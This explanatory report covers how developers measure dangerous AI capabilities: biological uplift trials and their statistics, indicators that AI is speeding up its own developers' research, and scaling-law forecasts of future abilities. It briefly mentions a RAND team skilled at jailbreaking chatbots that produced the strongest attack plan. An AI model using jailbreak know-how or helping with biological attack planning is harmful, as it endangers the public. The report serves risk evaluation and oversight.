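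Graders scored each answer out of 10 without knowing whether the person who wrote it had access to GPT-4. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and none of the differences were statistically significant. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as concerning. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but this could also have been due to chance.

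These figures do not show that experts gain more than students, because the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, while the students used the public version, which refused something in about 10% of their conversations. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could also detect only very large effects. OpenAI kept the trial small partly because every participant would learn something about creating biological threats.

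RAND, a research organisation, gave its participants much more time. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three to plan a fictional attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023.

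Four experts scored the plans for biological feasibility and four others for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is sensible because a plan fails if either the biology or the operations fail. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, which gave it 2.37 rather than the ordinary average of 2.88.

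Teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that these chatbots could not help with planning a biological attack. But their control group contained only four teams, and the published scores give a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

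The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which scored highest, at 5.24. The team owed this mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, and its plan skipped a round of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Two further teams, with little experience of biology or chatbots, came last and third from last. One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested the safeguards of 2023 as well as the models' knowledge.

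Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that both reports may have overstated their conclusions, because OpenAI measured access to information, RAND measured planning, and neither tested whether anyone could make a biological threat. He added that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

Anthropic found a much larger effect in 2025, according to its system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet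 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4.

For Opus 4, the absolute uplift was 38 percentage points and the relative uplift was about 2.5. But every participant made critical mistakes, so nobody produced a plan that would have worked as written.

Anthropic judged the result by the ratio of the two scores. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and thought that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. No plan in this trial could have reached 5 times, because the control score was 25% and a perfect score is only four times that. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, a perfect plan would have reached only 0.75.

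The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score, which is imprecise when the group is small. Anthropic measured this score at 25% ± 13%. If the true score was 12%, Opus 4's uplift was more than 5 times, and if it was 38%, the uplift was less than 1.7 times. Opus 4's measured ratio of 2.53 was below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the dangerous capability and applied stronger safeguards.

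In 2025, few developers were publishing human uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It did not include OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, which was by then 18 months old.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

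The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. The trial had five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA, and participants with models had a higher success rate on four of them. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can raise the rates for many steps at once.

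Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that lets the results of each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that people with AI models would succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the main result's by coincidence). The analysis gives an 85.5% chance that the AI models help at all. It was not planned before the trial, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result, but it uses far more of the data.

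The results also depend on where the pass mark is set. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing the virus fivefold. The original mark was unrealistic given the limited materials they had supplied, so they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. Changing a pass mark before seeing which group benefits is much better than changing it afterwards, but the change shows how little anyone knew in advance about what a novice could do.

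Records of how participants used the models help explain the results. The models could give clear instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models therefore requested their first materials sooner than the control group but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Both groups said YouTube helped them most, ahead of any single model. Some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

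An earlier, smaller pilot had suggested this use of trials. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) compared beginners who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with beginners who had only the internet. They had too few participants for a statistically significant result, but concluded that watching people work with an AI in a laboratory is useful for more than testing a hypothesis.

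Models help much more when all of the work happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had been scored on four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

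A developer that ran only a computer-based trial might therefore report an uplift of about 4, while one that ran only a laboratory trial might report 1.4 or no uplift. The two trials used different people and tasks, so the gap between these figures does not precisely measure how much laboratory work reduces uplift. But it is consistent with novices being limited by practical skill rather than information. Anthropic itself describes text-based trials as much weaker proxies for the real world, which also involves practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

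### How many people a trial needs

Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. With 75 people in each group, they would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high.

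Trials need many more people when success is rare. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the researchers accept, and is 1.96 for the conventional 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

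Suppose a model doubles novices' success rate from 6% to 12%. The formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

A slightly more exact calculation gives 356 people per group, or roughly 710 in total. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. They tested only for improvements in performance, not declines, which reduces the requirement to about 280 per group, or 560 in total, still well over three times what they had.

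The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as the effect shrinks or success becomes rarer, again with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 6% | 18% | about 110 |
| 6% | 12% | about 355 |
| 6% | 9% | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 2,900 |

The last row is probably closest to what a developer worries about, because a real attack is harder than any task in these trials and very few novices could complete one without help. But a developer is unlikely to recruit 5,800 people for a laboratory trial. Each participant in Hong and colleagues' trial could attend 39 four-hour sessions. If even 710 people attended that many, they would spend about 111,000 hours in the laboratory.

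Small trials are therefore likely to miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A developer can't tell from this null result whether the models gave novices no help or roughly doubled the number who succeed.

To show that a model is safe, the developer must choose the largest uplift it could tolerate, then show that the true uplift is smaller. Suppose novices succeed 6% of the time without the model and the developer could tolerate a rise to 9%. If the model does not help at all, the trial needs about 775 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of three percentage points with 95% confidence, and it needs more people if the model helps a little.

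This calculation also requires someone to decide how much uplift is tolerable. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and its later threshold of "meaningful" help did not settle the question.

OpenAI also pointed out that the conventional standard of significance is designed mainly to prevent false alarms, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a danger may be much worse. A developer could accept a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. If it also tested only for improvements, it would need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. One in five models that give no help would set off a false alarm, but this may be acceptable if the response is to do more testing rather than cancel the release.

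### Choices that move the answer

OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021. Hong and colleagues came fairly close to it by blocking AI tools, although their control group could still use web pages and videos made since then. Anthropic chose the internet as its baseline because it was the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The internet is becoming less of an alternative as search engines build AI into their results, and a control group that searches as people ordinarily do will increasingly use AI too.

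Another option is to give the control group last year's models and measure what the new one adds. In Anthropic's trials, Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.53 over internet access alone, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 under the same updated rubric. If the control groups were comparable, the uplift of Opus 4 over Sonnet 3.7 was only about 1.65. Comparing a new model with an older one is better for estimating how much one more release will change, provided attackers can get hold of the older one, while the internet is the better baseline for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's.

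The choice of participants can raise or lower the measured effect. A novice has more to learn than an expert but may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why their participants gained so little, even though trained scientists have worked well with AI in other studies. Experts need less help to do harm, and none of these trials tested them in a laboratory. Recruits also differ from the people they are meant to represent. The median age of OpenAI's students was 25, and the company thought they were too educated and experienced to represent typical undergraduates.

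Attackers are also unlikely to resemble the average volunteer. If a model enables one exceptionally determined person in a thousand to succeed, a trial of 153 people probably won't include anyone like that. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a later RAND paper, argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples can show that a model offers the right help, but measuring how many people would have failed without it requires a control group.

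Participants' skill with AI also matters. RAND gave its teams a two-page introduction to using a chatbot, and OpenAI taught its participants about prompting and common jailbreaks. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course before assigning them to groups, but 40% of those given the models never uploaded a picture to one. Participants who relied more heavily on the models were not significantly better at growing cells.

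Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In these cases the user limited the result, so a trial with such users underestimates what a more skilled user could achieve. Training participants thoroughly would be reasonable even when the threat model is about novices, because a novice with months to prepare would probably get better at using the model.

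Researchers must also decide how to handle multiple comparisons between the groups. OpenAI used five measures on five tasks with two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the comparisons had been independent, there would have been a 92% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a result here would need a p-value below 0.001.

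In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction. Walsh reports that the main public objection to the study was to this correction. Total accuracy would have been a natural main measure, and OpenAI would have needed no correction if it had committed to that measure beforehand. But choosing it after seeing the results would have been the kind of selection that the correction is meant to prevent.

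Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each involved a different skill. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the control group (p = 0.025). If the researchers had divided the 0.05 significance cutoff by the four tasks they tested this way, it would have been 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant. For a trial meant to give early warning, it seems better to report and investigate such a result than to dismiss it because it fails a corrected cutoff.

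### Results that arrive late

Hong and colleagues' trial ended on 22 August 2025, and they published the results on 18 February 2026. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. The results therefore cover a mixture of models, and participants did most of their work before the strongest ones arrived. When the paper was published, it could already cite system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

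Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), announced six days later, reports that the company's models now pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic can therefore no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them does not show that it is high. The company had supported Hong and colleagues' trial in the hope of better evidence, but found the results ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

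A trial that finds dangerous uplift is still useful when its results come late, because newer models will probably help people at least as much as the one tested. A null result goes out of date much faster, because the next model may fix whatever held the participants back. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools built for biology already make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the main problems their participants had.

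Developers could use slow laboratory trials to check the fast automated tests they run on every new model. They could give those tests to the models used in the trials and see which scores go with better laboratory work by participants. This would take several trials with models of different ability, since a single trial can't show how uplift changes as scores rise. The models of mid-2025 did better than experts on many biology tests but made little difference to what novices completed in the laboratory, so those tests, at least, seem to be poor predictors of laboratory uplift.

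A trial could also run continuously, with new volunteers joining both groups each month and those in the model group using the latest model. Researchers could then compare each model with a new control group and report results as soon as enough people had used that model. With success rates as low as 6%, though, they would need hundreds of volunteers per model, and at the pace of releases in 2025 they might have only a few weeks to recruit them.

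## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

An uplift trial works because researchers can withhold the model from half of the participants. They can't do this for the thresholds on AI research, which concern how quickly a whole developer is improving its models. For example, there is no otherwise identical company working without Claude to compare with Anthropic. An outside group could time volunteers on research tasks with and without a model, but the volunteers would lack the company's chips, private code and unreleased models. Finishing these tasks faster also doesn't necessarily mean improving AI faster.

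Developers therefore have to infer the acceleration from things they can count, and they hold most of the records. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the existing evidence was insufficient to measure the automation of AI research. It said access to better evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

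### Research tasks scored against people

The easiest thing to measure is whether a model can do one research task as well as a person. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

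The code and the checks stay the same, so this is a fair way to compare models. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed most of the inefficiency from the code they use for real training. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up.

In a more ambitious test, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the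 result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately chose the first set from moments when the researcher did badly, the 64% is useful for tracking progress between models but doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

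A model could do well on all of these tests and still change little in a company that used it badly or was short of chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies also track what happens in practice, including the capital share of research spending. If a laboratory's research budget shifted steadily from people to computing, that would suggest that machines were taking over the work, although rising chip prices could cause the same shift.

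### Counting code and hours

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much of that code people would have written without Claude. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to those errors for four years, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of research saved.

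Output per person has similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts all the time agents spend working, whether or not the work leads to a discovery.

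### Rating who leads the work

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 a model does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March figure at 1%, so almost all of the increase seems to have come in the five months to August.

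Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate AI's contribution or miss human work that left no written record, such as a spoken conversation. If the same model rated every month the same way, a constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. Anthropic could check for bias by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

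The index can also rise quickly even if the work changes slowly. Suppose that in February most tasks fell just short of AL4 because the person still gave one or two detailed instructions along the way. A slightly better model that didn't need those instructions could move a large share of tasks to AL4 within months. The share led by Claude would jump, although the researchers would save only a few minutes on each task.

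Epoch AI has also drawn up a taxonomy of AI research tasks, which OpenAI uses to sort its own records. Epoch cautions that a taxonomy alone is not enough to monitor progress towards automation. Neither the taxonomy nor the scale measures how much AI speeds up research. A task that Claude leads might take a tenth of the time it used to, or just as long if the supervisor has to check everything.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex,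 so tasks that would take a person days probably need at least as much.

Needing help doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since interns need help too. But the definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much help is too much, so an outsider couldn't show that OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

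### Why faster coding is not faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which coding takes 40, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 days, but the other work still takes 60. The project takes 64 days, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

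Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, and the speed-up would be less than 1.7 times. The table shows how much the speed-up depends on the share of the work that AI affects.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work becomes 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
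| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

AI would have to make about 56% of the work on a project ten times faster to double the project's pace. A fivefold speed-up, the figure in OpenAI's Critical threshold, would require about 89%. This is one reason a model could write most of a company's code without doubling the pace of the company's research.

AI can also create new work. If checking the code added 10 days to the same project, the total would be 74 days, and the speed-up would fall to 1.35. Anthropic reported this problem in an internal study of October 2026. In some of its teams, reading everything that interactive Claude sessions produced could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same study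 found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, and that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Amdahl's law may underestimate the speedup because it treats the project and the way people work on it as fixed. Once code takes little effort to write, a researcher can choose an approach that needs a lot of code and little else, or try ten ideas and keep the best. The shares in the table also change as models improve. If models began designing experiments in addition to coding them, a company could move from the first row to the third even if its models got no faster at coding.

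Computing power can also limit how much AI speeds up research, because better models don't automatically come with more chips. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines models by how much they speed up research labour, so a "3x AI" triples it, but tripling labour need not triple progress. If, for illustration, progress rose with the square root of research labour when the supply of chips was fixed, a company would need 4 times as much labour to go twice as fast, and 25 times as much to go five times as fast. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month since January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so we can't tell from the count whether AI or the extra computing power was responsible.

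### What people believe about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them seems to avoid these problems, because they know how they spend their day. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway.

METR's 2025 randomised trial is the best-known reason to doubt such answers. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. One developer, Domenic, supplied 19, including an update to the code that reads web addresses after a standard changed. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The same people therefore worked both with and without it, so the result could not be due to one group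 being more skilled than another.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet they thought AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). They may have noticed when the AI wrote code for them but overlooked the time they spent waiting for it or correcting it.

The tools of early 2025 are out of date, so METR started a second experiment. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (working about 1.2 times as fast), and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. Bowley warns against quoting the 18% as a finding, and METR (2026) considers the new data an unreliable signal.

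The main problem was that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If half of all developers work 1.2 times as fast with AI and the other half 3 times as fast, the average is 2.1. If four out of five in the faster half refuse to join, the average among the rest is only 1.5. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. When a developer runs several agents at once, it is also hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI in early 2026 than they did a year before, but its experiment can't show how much more.

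Neither staff surveys nor experiments give a reliable figure for 2026. Staff can overestimate their speed-up, while an experiment can underestimate it because the people who benefit most don't take part. A developer can't correct its surveys by dividing every answer by a constant, since nobody has measured the error with current models. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, but still finds the overall claim plausible. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

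Better survey questions might help a little. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their output was. Someone who builds a minor tool in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but has gained much less if the tool was hardly worth building. METR regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, partly because they are cheap.

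### Measuring the pace itself

All of these measures concern the work that goes into a model. A developer can also check whether new models are improving faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

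If such an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace has doubled. This measure comes closest to what the threshold describes, because it includes the effect of every bottleneck. However, it also includes the effect of new chips and new staff, so the developer must still work out how much of the speedup came from AI.

One release is not enough to establish a new pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic seemed to make at least six months' worth of normal progress in two months, at least three times the usual pace, and asks whether this was the start of a faster trend. But if Anthropic had made no progress in the next four months, its average pace over the six months would have been about normal.

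In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Given the bottlenecks, this is compatible with Claude writing most of the company's code and leading a quarter of its research. The finding also does not rule out a twofold acceleration that had just begun or that was partly due to extra chips.

METR reached a less reassuring estimate two months later. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unpublished model results, data on training and computing, and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and judged that growth in computing did not explain it.

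If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the two ends of the interval. Anthropic's September finding therefore fits METR's central estimate, but METR's results don't rule out that AI had already doubled the pace. The 80% is also very uncertain, so the true range is wider.

METR listed reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like an acceleration. But the pace could soon exceed the estimate if Anthropic automates more of its research. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, so readers have to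 trust METR's judgement more than usual.

The study also gives a rough check on the staff's impressions. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They were describing their own work, not the company's progress, so their figure and the study's could both be right. But a company that relied on the polls would think it had passed 2x long ago.

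### Finding out in time

A developer that relies on the index to detect faster progress will find out late. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. If the pace doubles, the index gains an extra 1.25 points a month. A developer comparing one model from the start of the period with one from the end needs an extra gain of about 7 points to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That takes between five and six months, in which the developer makes about as much progress as it would have made in eleven months at the old rate. Scores from models in between would shorten the delay, and uncertainty about the old trend would lengthen it.

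Finding the cause takes more time. METR's work with Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. If the pace of progress had doubled, that period would bring about five months of progress at the old pace. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. Evaluators already inside when the pace changed could start immediately, but they would still have to wait for enough models to measure the change.

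The counts of code, agent hours and AI-led work are available sooner, but nobody knows which values correspond to 2x. A developer could start to find out by comparing the counts with the index over several years, as long as the relationship between the two held steady. It may not, because once one bottleneck is removed, the same increase in AI-led work can produce a much larger acceleration. CSET warns for similar reasons that the most extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

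So a developer probably can't confirm in time that it has passed 2x, but it can notice when it is too close to 2x to rule that out. According to METR's figures, Anthropic was in that position by October 2026.

Companies could also run their own experiments. When a new model is ready, a developer could give it to a random half of its research teams and to the rest a month later. The second group would keep the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that drove people away from METR's second trial. The developer would learn how much one new model adds to a team's work, and could add up the gains over successive models. It would still not know how much faster the whole company was moving, because all the teams share the same chips, but it could measure how much AI helps without relying on what its staff believed.

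## Forecasting capabilities before they arrive

Testing can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold only after the model is trained, and some safeguards take months to build. So OpenAI applied its 2023 rules to forecasts as well as test results, and wanted its security hardened "by the time we hit" the High level.

A forecast has to leave enough time to build safeguards before the capability arrives. If new security measures take nine months to build and the forecast comes three months before the capability, the developer must either delay the model or go six months without them.

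### Triggers based on computing power

Under its first early-warning rule, OpenAI would repeat its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Models tend to improve steadily with more compute, so a developer that tests at every doubling should rarely see a large, unexpected jump between tests. A model trained with ten times its predecessor's effective compute passes three doublings, so it would be tested three times before training ends.

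The rule works less well for gains made after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Davidson and colleagues' survey showed that fine-tuning with little compute can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute several times would. A developer that tracked only the compute it used would see almost no increase and no reason to test. Effective compute is supposed to include such gains, but the developer has to test the model to measure them, so it can't use effective compute to decide when to test.

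Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests a version of a model from partway through development if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework also covers small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, which OpenAI can recognise only if it has written down what it expected.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

A developer can train a series of small models in the same way as the large one it is planning, measure how they improve with size, and extend the curve. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted the curve

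L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c

where C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The models behind the fit had one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results, and it proved accurate.

Loss says little about whether a model can hack, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. This time it used models with up to one-thousandth of the compute, and the curve

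−(average log of the pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive. Suppose a model with one ten-thousandth of the planned compute solves a typical problem 5% of the time, and a model with one-thousandth solves it 13.5% of the time. The negative logs are about 3 and 2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the figure by two-thirds. Three more tenfold increases bring it to 2 × (2/3)³ ≈ 0.59, which corresponds to a pass rate of 55%. If the smaller model's true rate was 4%, the forecast would be 62%, so a small error at the bottom of the curve becomes a larger one at the top.

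OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's coding performance before training finished. It had sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for the third-easiest group and almost as close for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The 15 missing problems matter more for safety than the easy ones. The method can't use a problem that the small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and many dangerous abilities will look like that at first. More attempts per problem can help. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar curve to the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts, and finds that this number affects how predictable the results are. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 63%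 chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, which is high enough to plot. But the developer is then forecasting success within 1,000 attempts, which is more relevant to an attacker who can check each attempt than to a novice in a laboratory.

Extrapolation can also get the direction of change wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast based on the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

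Outsiders rarely have the small models or the compute figures that this method needs. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* compares its author's earlier forecast of GPT-4's loss, 1.87, with an estimated true value of about 1.85. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the paper infers the second figure from GPT-4's score on a multiple-choice exam.

### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

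Researchers without their own series of small models can use models trained by others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%.

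To predict a harder test, they fed a model's three numbers into an S-shaped curve:

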